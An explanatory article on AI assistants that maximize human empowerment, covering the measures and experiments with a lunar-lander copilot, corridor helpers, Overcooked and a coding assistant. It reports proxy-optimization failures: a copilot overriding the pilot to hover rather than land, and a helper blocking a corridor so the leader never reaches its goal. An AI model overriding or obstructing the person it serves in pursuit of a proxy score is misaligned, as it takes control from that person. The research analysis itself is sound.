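# How AI systems that maximize human empowerment can fail

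## What it means for an AI to maximize a person's empowerment

In research on AI assistants, empowerment measures how much a person's actions can influence future states of the world. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced the measure to describe how much control an animal or a robot has over what it senses. Other researchers have since proposed it as an objective for machines that help people. An assistant with this objective tries to increase what a person can bring about, rather than guessing what the person wants. It can still harm or hinder the person it serves, or somebody else, and supporters of the proposal are among those who have warned about this.

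The proposal responds to a difficulty with the usual approach, goal inference, in which a machine estimates a person's goal from their behaviour and then helps them achieve it. The best-known formal version of goal inference is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2016. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward (a number that scores how well things go), but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine has to infer this from the person's behaviour while helping them.

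The machine's guess about a person's goal can be wrong, and *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), gives two reasons. The machine needs a human model, meaning assumptions about what a person can do and how they choose, and real people may not choose the way the model assumes. It also needs a set of candidate goals, and it can't infer the real goal if that goal is missing from the set. In the paper's example, a robot operates several doors in front of a person who wants to go through door C. The robot infers B, so it helps with the wrong door. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), adds that people may not know their own goals and that their preferences change.

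Even an AI that correctly guesses a person's goal must still choose how to help. Du and colleagues imagine a person in a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end. The person gets there either way, but doesn't control their own movement while being carried.

The alternative is to raise the person's ability to control the environment, whatever the person then does with it. In the door scene, the robot would open B and C. Opening A or D as well would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. Such an assistant is goal-agnostic, meaning it is not given the person's goal and does not estimate it.

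### Bits and channel capacity

To optimize "being able to do more", an assistant needs to measure it as a number. The measure comes from information theory and is expressed in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding out which of four equally likely doors someone went through takes two such questions, so knowing the door amounts to two bits of information.

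Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity tells about another. Here the first quantity is the person's action and the second is the later state of the world. As a formula,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action. If every door opens onto the same room, the mutual information is zero, because there was nothing to find out. It is also zero if there are four rooms but a lottery decides which one the person ends up in. The outcome is then uncertain, and the action tells nothing about it.

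Mutual information depends on how often the person takes each action. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the highest mutual information between actions and later states that any way of choosing actions could produce. Engineers use the same quantity for the most information a noisy line can reliably carry. Klyubin and colleagues treat acting as sending a message down such a line. The message is a sequence of n actions, and the output is the agent's sensor reading n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, so it is zero when nothing the agent does makes a difference that it can sense.

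The idea of empowerment came from looking for what sugar around a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money in a bank account have in common. Each brings more options. *Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. Players of the board game Othello had similarly come to value "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Counting actions doesn't work as a general measure, though, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. The survey's simplest form of the measure counts states instead. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so each doubling of that number adds one bit.

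The original measure covers only influence that the agent itself can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues, for example, exclude a person's control over a neuron that they can make fire without ever noticing. In their versions for AI assistants, Du and colleagues, like Myers and colleagues, use the state of the world in place of the agent's sensor reading, so a person's score can include effects that the person never notices.

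### Three measures at four doors

Suppose a person stands in front of four unlocked doors, each leading to a different room. The person can reach four states, so the channel capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This holds for anyone who can open a door, whatever their habits, because the calculation uses whichever way of choosing gives the highest value, which here is picking a door at random with equal odds. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes that way of choosing as a device for scoring a state, "not a model of what the human will do".

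Myers and colleagues use a different quantity, effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the actions a person actually tends to take and later states. They do so partly because an assistant can record what a person does, but not what a more capable or more adventurous version of that person would do. In the four-door example, a person who always takes the same door has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, because anyone who knows their habits learns nothing new from seeing them act. Locking the other three doors would not change that score.

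Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that capacity has no clear meaning in terms of reaching goals. Their alternative, goal-attainment power (they call it individual power), starts from a set of goals a person might have. For each one the assistant works out C, the discounted chance that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it. Discounting makes later success count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a goal that the person is sure to reach in three steps has C = 0.9³, or about 0.73. The measure then combines the goals:

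I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum is over all possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty scores log₂ k bits, so a person who can choose any of the four doors again has 2 bits.

The exponent ζ gives more weight to goals a person can reach reliably. If ζ were 1, someone who can reach two goals for certain would score 1 bit, the same as someone with an even chance at each of four. With ζ = 2, the first person still scores 1 bit, but the second scores log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0. Heitzig and Potham derive the requirement that ζ exceed 1 from a set of axioms, and they suggest the value 2 partly for its symmetry. With that value, a person who can choose any of the four doors scores 2 bits, and a person pushed through one at random scores −2 bits.

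With ζ = 2 and ignoring the discount, a person who gets through the door they want 80% of the time has a goal-attainment power of log₂(4 × 0.64), or about 1.36 bits. Their capacity depends on the source of the other 20%. If they sometimes choose the wrong door, capacity stays at 2 bits, because they could have chosen better. If each door leads to one of the wrong rooms 20% of the time, capacity falls to about 0.96 bits. The table gives all three measures for four such people. When an error occurs, the three wrong doors or rooms are equally likely.

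| Person at the four doors | Empowerment (channel capacity) | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all four equally, never slips | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Always takes the same door, could reach any | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Wants each equally often, takes a wrong door 20% of the time | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Wants each equally often, ends up in a wrong room 20% of the time because of the building | 0.96 bits | 0.96 bits | 1.36 bits |

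The third row shows that slips can raise effective empowerment. Someone who wants the same door every time but takes a different one 20% of the time scores about 1.04 bits, while someone who never slips scores 0, because a slip is also an action with a distinct result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that, once the goal is fixed, a person who pursues it without any randomness generates no information of this kind, however well they succeed.

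### What the assistant maximizes, and what it needs

Each of these numbers describes one situation at one moment, but the assistant maximizes a total over time. Myers and colleagues' assistant adds up the person's score at every step, with later steps counting for less, so it may accept a lower score now to get a higher one later. Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a chosen weight, to an ordinary reward for general matters such as avoiding collisions. Heitzig and Potham use soft maximization, which makes their assistant more likely to take higher-scoring actions but doesn't make it always take the top-scoring one.

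None of these measures requires knowing the person's goal, but the assistant does need a world model, which describes which actions lead to which states. Computing channel capacity requires only that model and a list of the actions available to the person. Effective empowerment also requires observing the person's behaviour, and Myers and colleagues list the need for access to the person's actions among the main limitations of their method. Goal-attainment power requires more still, because someone has to specify a set of goals and the human model has to cover how the person would act under each one, including goals they have never had.

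A common model of human choice is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, but not always. The probability of each option is proportional to e^(β × value), where β (beta) is higher for more reliable choosers. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they settle on the best option. In the four-door example, if the wanted door has a value of 1 and the others 0, the person takes the right door with probability e^β / (e^β + 3), which is 80% when β is about 2.5. The 1.36 bits above are therefore the score of a person with that β. An assistant that assumed a higher β would overestimate the same person's power.

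The planning horizon is how far into the future the assistant looks when it measures or maximizes empowerment. Du and colleagues treat it as a setting for the designer to choose. With a one-step horizon, the four rooms count equally. With a longer one, the room that opens onto the street counts for more than the three that are cupboards. Myers and colleagues use a single discount factor to set both how far ahead the measured state lies, which is about ten steps on average at 0.9, and how much future scores count. Heitzig and Potham use separate factors for the delay before a person reaches a goal and for the weight the assistant gives to the person's future power.

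Finally, the designer has to decide whose empowerment counts. Myers and colleagues assume a single person and warn practitioners to be careful about whose empowerment they maximize. Heitzig and Potham combine the scores of a whole population, giving the most weight to the people with the least power. The calculation has no score for anyone the designer leaves out, so a bystander affected by someone else's assistant is treated only as part of the environment.

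### The main proposals and Goodhart's law

Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton proposed in 2016 that companion characters in video games should maximize a combination of their own empowerment and the player's. A year later Salge and Polani suggested replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics with three empowerment rules, one of which was to keep the human's empowerment high. Du and colleagues applied the idea to an assistant that helped real users fly a simulated lunar lander. In 2022 Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques used a related measure to train artificial agents to preserve another agent's choices. Myers and colleagues then developed effective empowerment for larger environments, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a language model that helps programmers. Heitzig and Potham's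 objective is the main proposal based on goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) compares how empowerment-maximizing and goal-inferring assistants affect a bystander.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they really want. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what they want once the optimization is strong. Empowerment is a proxy, since Ellis and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for the person's own reward. Goodhart's law applies to it even if, as has been argued, it is the best proxy available.

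## A lunar-lander copilot that hovered, and helpers that blocked the way

Du and colleagues tested their assistant on people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. To their knowledge, nobody had successfully used empowerment to assist real users before. The player controls a main thruster and one thruster on each side, and the flags change position each round. A round ends when the craft lands, crashes, leaves the screen or runs out of time. Most people find the game very hard, so a copilot had plenty of room to help.

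The player and the copilot control the same craft, an arrangement that researchers call shared autonomy. The copilot sees the player's command and can replace it with another. Du and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to prefer those that lead to more reward. The reward was

R = R_original + c_emp × E_human

where R_original is the reward for landing between the flags, E_human is the estimate of the player's empowerment, and c_emp is its weight. The copilot couldn't see the flags. It did keep a record of the player's last 20 commands, though, and the landing reward gave it a reason to work out from them where the player was heading. So this copilot was not purely goal-agnostic, and the experiment tested the effect of adding an empowerment term to a copilot that already tried to land.

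Computing the channel capacity takes too long for a copilot that has to learn while somebody plays. Du and colleagues instead simulated 10 random sequences of thruster commands from the craft's current state and took the variance of the 10 final positions, so widely scattered positions meant a high score. They tested this estimate on a pendulum, whose true empowerment is known, and it correctly peaked with the pendulum upright. But variance includes scatter caused by chance as well as scatter caused by the pilot, so a patch of sky with gusty wind would get a high score even though the pilot has less control there. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes equal noise everywhere.

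Twenty people aged 21 to 49 took part. After 25 practice rounds, each played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the empowerment term and 50 with one trained without it. They didn't know how the copilots differed, and the order varied between participants to cancel out the effect of practice. Both copilots had already trained for 500 rounds with a simulated pilot, and they kept learning as each person played. Participants landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001).

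How much the empowerment term helped depended on what was wrong with the pilot. In earlier runs with simulated pilots, it raised the landing rate from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time. It made almost no difference for a pilot that kept repeating its last action (38.4% without the term, 37.3% with it).

The survey gives weaker evidence that people felt more in control. Participants rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the empowerment copilot higher than the other for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55) and for leaving them enough control of the craft (4.7 against 3.6). They also agreed less that it often overrode useful commands (4.5 against 5.35). Because asking seven questions raises the chance of a fluke, Du and colleagues also reported p-values with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each one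 by the number of questions. Only the result for making the task easier remained statistically significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.007. For the question about control, the p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.175. The survey is therefore good evidence that the copilot made landing easier, but only a hint that people felt they had more control, which an empowerment objective is supposed to increase.

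### Why the copilot hovered

Participants' comments suggested that the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters. Most could work with this tradeoff. When Du and colleagues set c_emp too high, though, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

Some made-up numbers show how this happens. Suppose a landing earns 100 points once, the estimated empowerment is 10 at every step in the air, and a round can last 1,000 steps. If c_emp is 0.001, hovering for the whole round earns 0.001 × 10 × 1,000 = 10 points, and landing is the better choice. If c_emp is 0.1, hovering earns 1,000 points. Landing would then cost the copilot most of its reward, because a craft on the ground can't go anywhere and the round is over. The two choices break even when c_emp is 0.01. (The example leaves out discounting and any penalty for running out of time.)

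The empowerment estimate also gave the copilot little incentive to leave the player in charge. It depends on the craft's state and on random commands, so it is the same whether the player or the copilot brought the craft to that state. A stable hover scores well because a pilot could go in many directions from it, even if the copilot then overrides every attempt to leave.

Du and colleagues avoided the problem by testing weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and keeping the one that worked best, 0.001. They could compare weights by counting landings because they knew that players wanted to land. A designer who doesn't know what users want has no comparable measure of success.

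Copilots that don't maximize empowerment can also prevent landings. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), eight people flew a lander alone and with two different copilots, neither of which was given the landing site's location. Alone, people landed in the right place in 14% of rounds. One copilot adjusted every command towards what an expert might do. With it, people landed in the right place in 68.2% of rounds, but another 13.8% ran out of time without any landing, which never happened when people flew alone. In a simulation of a robot arm reaching for targets, the same kind of copilot reduced an expert program from 18.8 targets a minute to none, possibly because the copilot lacked the target's exact location.

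Their other copilot intervened only when its own action was better than the player's for every possible landing site. If the craft is about to flip over, levelling it is better wherever the player wants to land. If the player is steering left, steering right would be worse for sites on the left, so the copilot leaves the player's command alone. With it, people landed in the right place in 91.7% of rounds and ran out of time in only 0.1%. They also rated their own influence over the craft about as high as when they flew alone. The two lander studies used different controls and training, so the 91.7% and Du and colleagues' 33% aren't directly comparable. The selective copilot also needs more information, namely a set of possible goals and an expert program's estimate of how good each action is for each goal.

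### When guessing the goal works better

McMahan and colleagues argue that Du and colleagues' method usually does worse than goal inference, because it doesn't directly help anyone reach a goal. Du and colleagues had compared the two themselves, in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trap a person. A robot can see the person and the blocks, and can move the blocks, but it doesn't know which square the person wants to reach. In this small world, the researchers could estimate empowerment more directly, by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. They ran 100 trials of each condition. The step counts in the table are averages over the successful trials only.

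| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the real one | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, real one missing | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |
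| Variance estimate of empowerment | 99% (8.79 steps) | 100% (6.71 steps) |
| Robot that knows the goal | 100% (4.1 steps) | 100% (1.91 steps) |

Goal inference did better than empowerment when the robot had a short list of goals that included the right one. It always succeeded, and a person starting from the centre needed only about half as many steps. When the list was long or lacked the right goal, the robot sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person wanted to reach. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no further clue about their goal, so it never corrected its mistake. An empowerment-maximizing robot would have moved the block, because being stuck behind it left the person worse off. Du and colleagues took this as a reason to look for hybrids of the two methods.

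Empowerment did well here partly because of the task. The goal was an ordinary square on the grid, so a person who could move around freely could also reach it. When reviewers asked what sort of environment would mislead the method, the team gave the example of a goal inside a tunnel. A person in a tunnel can only go forwards or back, so reaching that goal means losing empowerment.

### A helper in the mouth of a corridor

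*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a case much like the tunnel, except that both agents are programs. One, the leader, tries to get an apple. The other, the helper, tries to give the leader as much choice as possible but has no information about the apple. One of the paper's measures of choice is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps. Another is the entropy of the leader's state n steps later (how uncertain that state is, in bits), given how the leader actually behaves. If the world is deterministic, this entropy equals the leader's effective empowerment over a sequence of n actions.

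The helper has two settings for its planning horizon. The number n sets how far ahead it looks when it measures how much choice the leader has at one moment, and the discount factor sets how much weight it gives to the leader's choice at later moments.

In the experiment, the apple lay at the end of a short dead-end passage. The leader could get it without help, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. With a high discount factor, the helper did so when n was large, but when n was small it stayed in the entrance to the passage and the leader never got the apple. Counting states and measuring entropy gave the same result. Since both measures use the leader's actual behaviour, replacing channel capacity with effective empowerment doesn't by itself prevent this kind of blocking.

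The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller layout of 11 squares, with a three-by-three room and a two-square corridor leading off the middle of one side. The apple is in the far square of the corridor. The leader stands in the room beside the entrance, can move one square at a time or stay put, and will walk to the apple and remain there if it can. The helper can keep away or stand in the first square of the corridor, in which case the leader waits outside. The table gives the number of squares the leader can reach within n steps in each case.

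| n | Corridor open, leader at the apple | Corridor blocked, leader waiting outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 or more | 11 | 9 |

When n is 1, a leader at the apple can only stay or step back, while a leader outside can stay or move to any of three neighbouring squares. The helper keeps the leader out of the corridor because it has fewer options there. When n is 5, a leader at the apple can get back to every square in the room, so blocking the corridor would only reduce the leader's options by two squares.

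Whether the helper blocks the corridor also depends on the discount factor. Suppose n is 1. If the corridor is open, the leader has 5 squares within reach at the start, 3 when it steps into the corridor and 2 at every step after that. If the corridor is blocked, it has 4 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.1, the totals are 5.32 for leaving the corridor open and 4.44 for blocking it, so the helper keeps away. With a factor of 0.7, they are 10.37 and 13.33, so the helper blocks it. (Franzmeyer and colleagues tried the same two discount factors in their experiment.) In this example, a short-sighted measure of choice does more harm when the helper gives more weight to the leader's future.

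When Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method in the same layout, however, raising n had the opposite effect. The helper left the passage clear when n was 1 or 2 and blocked it when n was 3 or more. In a second layout, where the leader could get the apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open, the method succeeded when n was between 2 and 5 and failed at the other values up to 12. Only n = 2 worked in both layouts. The original code used n = 10, which failed in both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the estimate mixed the helper's own empowerment with the leader's. One could find the right n only by checking whether the leader got its apple, which is information the helper was supposed to do without.

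Looking further ahead also helps only if the leader can come back from the apple. Suppose a gate locks behind the leader as it reaches the apple. The leader can then reach only one square, however large n is. With a discount factor of 0.7, blocking the corridor now gets the higher score for every n. Landing a spacecraft is similar because it ends the round. In the lander experiment, only the separate landing reward gave the copilot a reason to allow a landing.

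### Keeping options open and using them

Franzmeyer and colleagues base the argument for giving people more options on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to want some of the same things along the way, such as resources or staying alive. They cite a result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best action for most possible goals is the one that leaves more future states available. If you know nothing about a person's goal, giving them more options is therefore likely to help, but Franzmeyer and colleagues add that it isn't guaranteed to help any particular person.

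Keeping a person's options open seems to help them less as they come closer to getting what they want. Early on, open options help with almost any goal. Near the end, the person has to give up the alternatives, and an assistant that still counts them will treat reaching the goal as a loss. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* names this as perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment, including when people knowingly make a commitment that limits them. Options and goals can conflict even without anything as final as a landing. In randomly generated one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that scores for influence and for goal attainment tended to rise together, but the same state ranked highest on both only about half the time.

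A helper that maximizes choice can still do very well when danger, rather than commitment, limits someone's options. Franzmeyer and colleagues put three helpers into a game of tag in which other programs chased the leader. They used a simpler measure of choice, the uncertainty of the leader's next action, which is low when the leader is cornered and high when it has several ways out. The helpers learned to shield the leader and protected it better than helpers that received the leader's own reward, probably because the simpler measure gave them feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changed mostly when a chaser caught the leader. In another game, two programs had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the choice-maximizing helper did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward.

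### A better estimate, with simulated people

Some of the failures in these experiments come from how empowerment is estimated, not from the objective itself. Myers and colleagues replaced the variance of random rollouts with an estimate that a neural network learns from experience. The network converts the current situation and a later state into lists of numbers, called representations, and scores how well the two match. Through contrastive training, it learns to give high scores to pairs that occurred together and low scores to mismatched pairs.

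The network learns two versions of the score. Both take account of the current state and the assistant's action, but only one of them also includes the person's action. Subtracting one from the other gives, up to a constant,

log P(later state | current state, person's action) − log P(later state | current state)

which is how much more likely the later state became once the person's action was known. The average of this difference is the mutual information between the person's action and the later state, and so the assistant can use the difference as its reward. At the four doors, someone who uses all of them equally often has a 1 in 4 chance of ending up in any given room. Once you know which door they opened, the chance of the corresponding room is 1. The difference is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits, the same effective empowerment as before. For someone who always takes the same door, both probabilities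 are 1 and the difference is 0.

Myers and colleagues first tried their assistant in the grid with movable blocks. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' method, though it took longer to learn. In harder versions with 5, 7 and 10 blocks, it earned clearly higher rewards than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Here too, a version that maximized empowerment only at the current step did far worse than one that looked ahead with a discount factor of 0.9.

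The next test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to pass ingredients and dishes to each other. The assistant saw the kitchen as an image. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens, including results for an assistant that tried to infer the person's reward.

| Kitchen | Contrastive estimate | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
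|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In the cramped room, an assistant acting at random was more than 13 times as useful as one that maximized the older estimate. Reward inference also did worse than random actions there. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the older method did no better than random, though the difference is too small to say it did worse. The new assistant learned some sensible habits. In one case, it waited for the other cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. Following the other cook's lead made that cook's action more effective.

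All the people in these tests were simulated. The cook in Overcooked was a program that had learned to play by imitation. Myers and colleagues say that real people may behave differently, and their estimate of empowerment depends directly on how the person behaves. Influence and success also mostly go together in their tasks, because a person with a clear path or a steady supply of onions has more influence and gets more done. The results show that a poor estimate of empowerment can make an assistant worse than no assistant at all, but we can't tell from them whether a good estimate would keep an assistant from blocking the entrance to a corridor.

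### Shared control in 2025 and 2026

Ellis and colleagues have since tested an empowerment objective with real programmers, but recent experiments on shared control of machines have mostly used other methods. *FlashBack* (2025), for example, presents a faster copilot that learns from expert behaviour, and reports tests on Lunar Lander and on a real robot that inserts a peg into a hole. People who used the robot with and without the copilot, without knowing which was which, rated the assisted version more helpful, collaborative and trustworthy.

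Goal inference has also improved, although the older complaints about it persist. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 11 of 12 users preferred a new goal-inferring robot to direct control and to two earlier assistants. They said one earlier assistant "often resisted their inputs" and the other kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. The first complaint is close to what happened with the hovering copilot, so a pilot who has to fight the controls can't conclude much from that about which objective the machine has.

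Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, make the amount of help depend on how sure the machine is. Their system keeps a probability for every candidate goal and mixes the person's command with an expert program's command:

action = (1 − γ) × person's command + γ × expert's command

Here γ is the share of control that the machine takes, not a discount factor. At γ = 0.2, the person supplies 80% of the movement. Farhadi and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how the value of help varies, that the best γ falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as the surroundings become more restrictive. In tests that included people moving a cursor and a simulated robot arm, they report a success rate 6.3% higher than that of earlier methods. Such a machine does less when it is unsure of the person's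 goal. Du and colleagues' copilot instead did something that should be useful for any goal, and gave it the same weight however clear the pilot's intention became.

How much help is right also depends on the person's skill. *AssistDLO* (2026) compared ways of helping people use a remote-controlled robot to handle flexible objects such as ropes and cables. Some versions of the system corrected the person's movements, and another only gave them a clearer view. Beginners favoured the physical help, while experts preferred the clearer view because it left them in full control, and found the physical interventions harder to anticipate. The same correction can therefore increase a beginner's control and reduce an expert's, and an estimate based on random commands, like the one in the lander, can't capture this difference.

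## A coding assistant trained to stop at the user's decisions

Autocomplete tools for programmers can also take over too much. They predict what the program should do next, and if the prediction is wrong, the programmer has to read the suggested code and delete it. Ellis and colleagues trained a language model to write only text that the programmer would predictably have typed anyway, and then stop. Their method, Empower, needs a collection of finished programs and a language model that can calculate how likely a piece of text is. It doesn't need ratings from users or an estimate of their goals.

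### Where the rule stops

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Empower uses these probabilities to cut training examples out of finished programs:

1. Pick a random point in a program and treat everything before it as what the user has typed so far.
2. Have a language model calculate how likely the text that actually follows is, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens as the text gets longer.
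3. Keep the longest continuation for which −log₂ p < η, where p is the probability of the whole continuation and η (eta) is a threshold that the designer chooses.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and stop.

The negative log-likelihood, −log₂ p, is 0 for text that is certain, 1 for text with a probability of 50%, and 4 for text with a probability of about 6%.

Suppose the finished program is a function that averages a list of scores:

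```python
def average(scores):
    if len(scores) == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The random point falls in the second line, just after `if len(sc`. The table shows what follows, with made-up probabilities.

| Next piece | Probability of this piece | Probability of everything so far | −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ores)` | 99% | 99% | 0.01 |
| `== 0:` | 96% | 95% | 0.07 |
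| `return` | 90% | 86% | 0.23 |
| `0` | 50% | 43% | 1.23 |
| the last line | 90% | 38% | 1.38 |

With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability of at least 80%. The assistant therefore learns to finish the condition, write `return` and stop, so the programmer decides what the average of an empty list should be. With η = 4, the minimum falls to about 6%, and the assistant learns to write the whole function, including what it returns for an empty list. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 in their simulations and 4 in their study with real programmers, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer the higher value.

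The rule can also end a continuation where the user has nothing to decide, because small uncertainties add up. If every token is 99% likely, a threshold of 0.32 ends the continuation after 22 tokens.

### The link to empowerment

To apply effective empowerment to code, Ellis and colleagues treat the next token the user types as the action and the program text that comes after it as the later state. A predictable token carries almost no information. In the example, `ores)` carries about 0.08 bits if there is only one alternative. If the value after `return` is 0 half the time, `None` 30% of the time and something else 20% of the time, the choice carries about 1.5 bits. By writing the predictable part, the assistant brings the user to a point where their next action has more influence.

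The derivation starts from the same definition of mutual information as before, written from the side of the action:

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) ≤ H(A) ≈ −log₂ p

The method depends on several simplifications. Ellis and colleagues consider only the user's next action, while the earlier version of effective empowerment also counted later steps. They use H(A), the uncertainty about that action, as an upper limit on its influence. H(A) is an average over everything the user might type, but they estimate it from the one continuation in the file. They also assume that the language model's probabilities match the user's own habits. They call the result a rough approximation that works well in practice for choosing completions.

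Mutual information also doesn't measure how much a difference matters. Naming a variable `total` instead of `result` changes the later text just as surely as returning `None` instead of 0.

### What 18 programmers preferred

Each participant worked on a short Python problem, simulating either a player walking around a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researchers could see which assistant was which. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, after training with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

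| Result | Empower | Untrained model, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| People who would most enjoy using it | 14 | 4 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

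The paper's headline figures come from these results: 78% of people preferred Empower, which had a 31% higher acceptance rate and made 38% fewer suggestions. The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). The 31% is a relative increase; acceptance rose by less than two percentage points. People still rejected more than nine in ten of Empower's suggestions, which is hard to reconcile with the description of an assistant that "completes the obvious and no more". The loose threshold may partly explain the rejections.

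The 26% drop in characters deleted per accepted suggestion is also less impressive than it looks, because Empower's suggestions were 47% shorter on average. If the accepted suggestions were typical in length, people deleted a larger share of the text they accepted from Empower than from the other assistant.

The study is reasonable evidence that programmers liked a quieter assistant. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because other training methods can also make an assistant quieter. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent, so making a suggestion is better than staying silent only if its chance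 of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Those changes resemble Empower's, although nobody measured empowerment. Empower's practical advantage is that it doesn't need ongoing feedback from users.

### The simulated programmer and the 192% gain

Ellis and colleagues also tested assistants on 554 competitive programming problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. In each round, the assistant suggested some code, and the programmer accepted or rejected it, then added up to 10 tokens of its own. The main baseline was ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained the assistant to write the next 10 or 20 tokens of a program, wherever they ended. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

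| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | SFT, 20 tokens | Untrained, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

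The 2025 abstract reports an average gain of 192% over an SFT baseline, but the average over the six rows here is about 107%, and only the first row, at 191%, comes close to the reported figure. SFT is also a weak baseline, since it did worse than no training in four of the six rows. Compared with the untrained models, Empower's average gain is about 84%. This is still a large and consistent improvement, and it makes it less likely that people in the user study preferred Empower only because it had extra training on code. The abstract of the version that Ellis and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 keeps the 78% and 31% figures but omits the 38% and 192% figures.

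The simulation gave a cautious assistant an advantage, because the simulated programmer couldn't change code once it was in the file and so couldn't fix a wrong guess after accepting it. The baselines also don't include a programmer working alone, so the results rank the assistants but don't show how much any of them helped.

### Predictable code can contain a decision

In the averaging example, `return` had a probability of 90%, so the assistant wrote it even at the strict threshold. But `return` rules out raising an error, which might be the right response to an empty list in a program that handles medical results.

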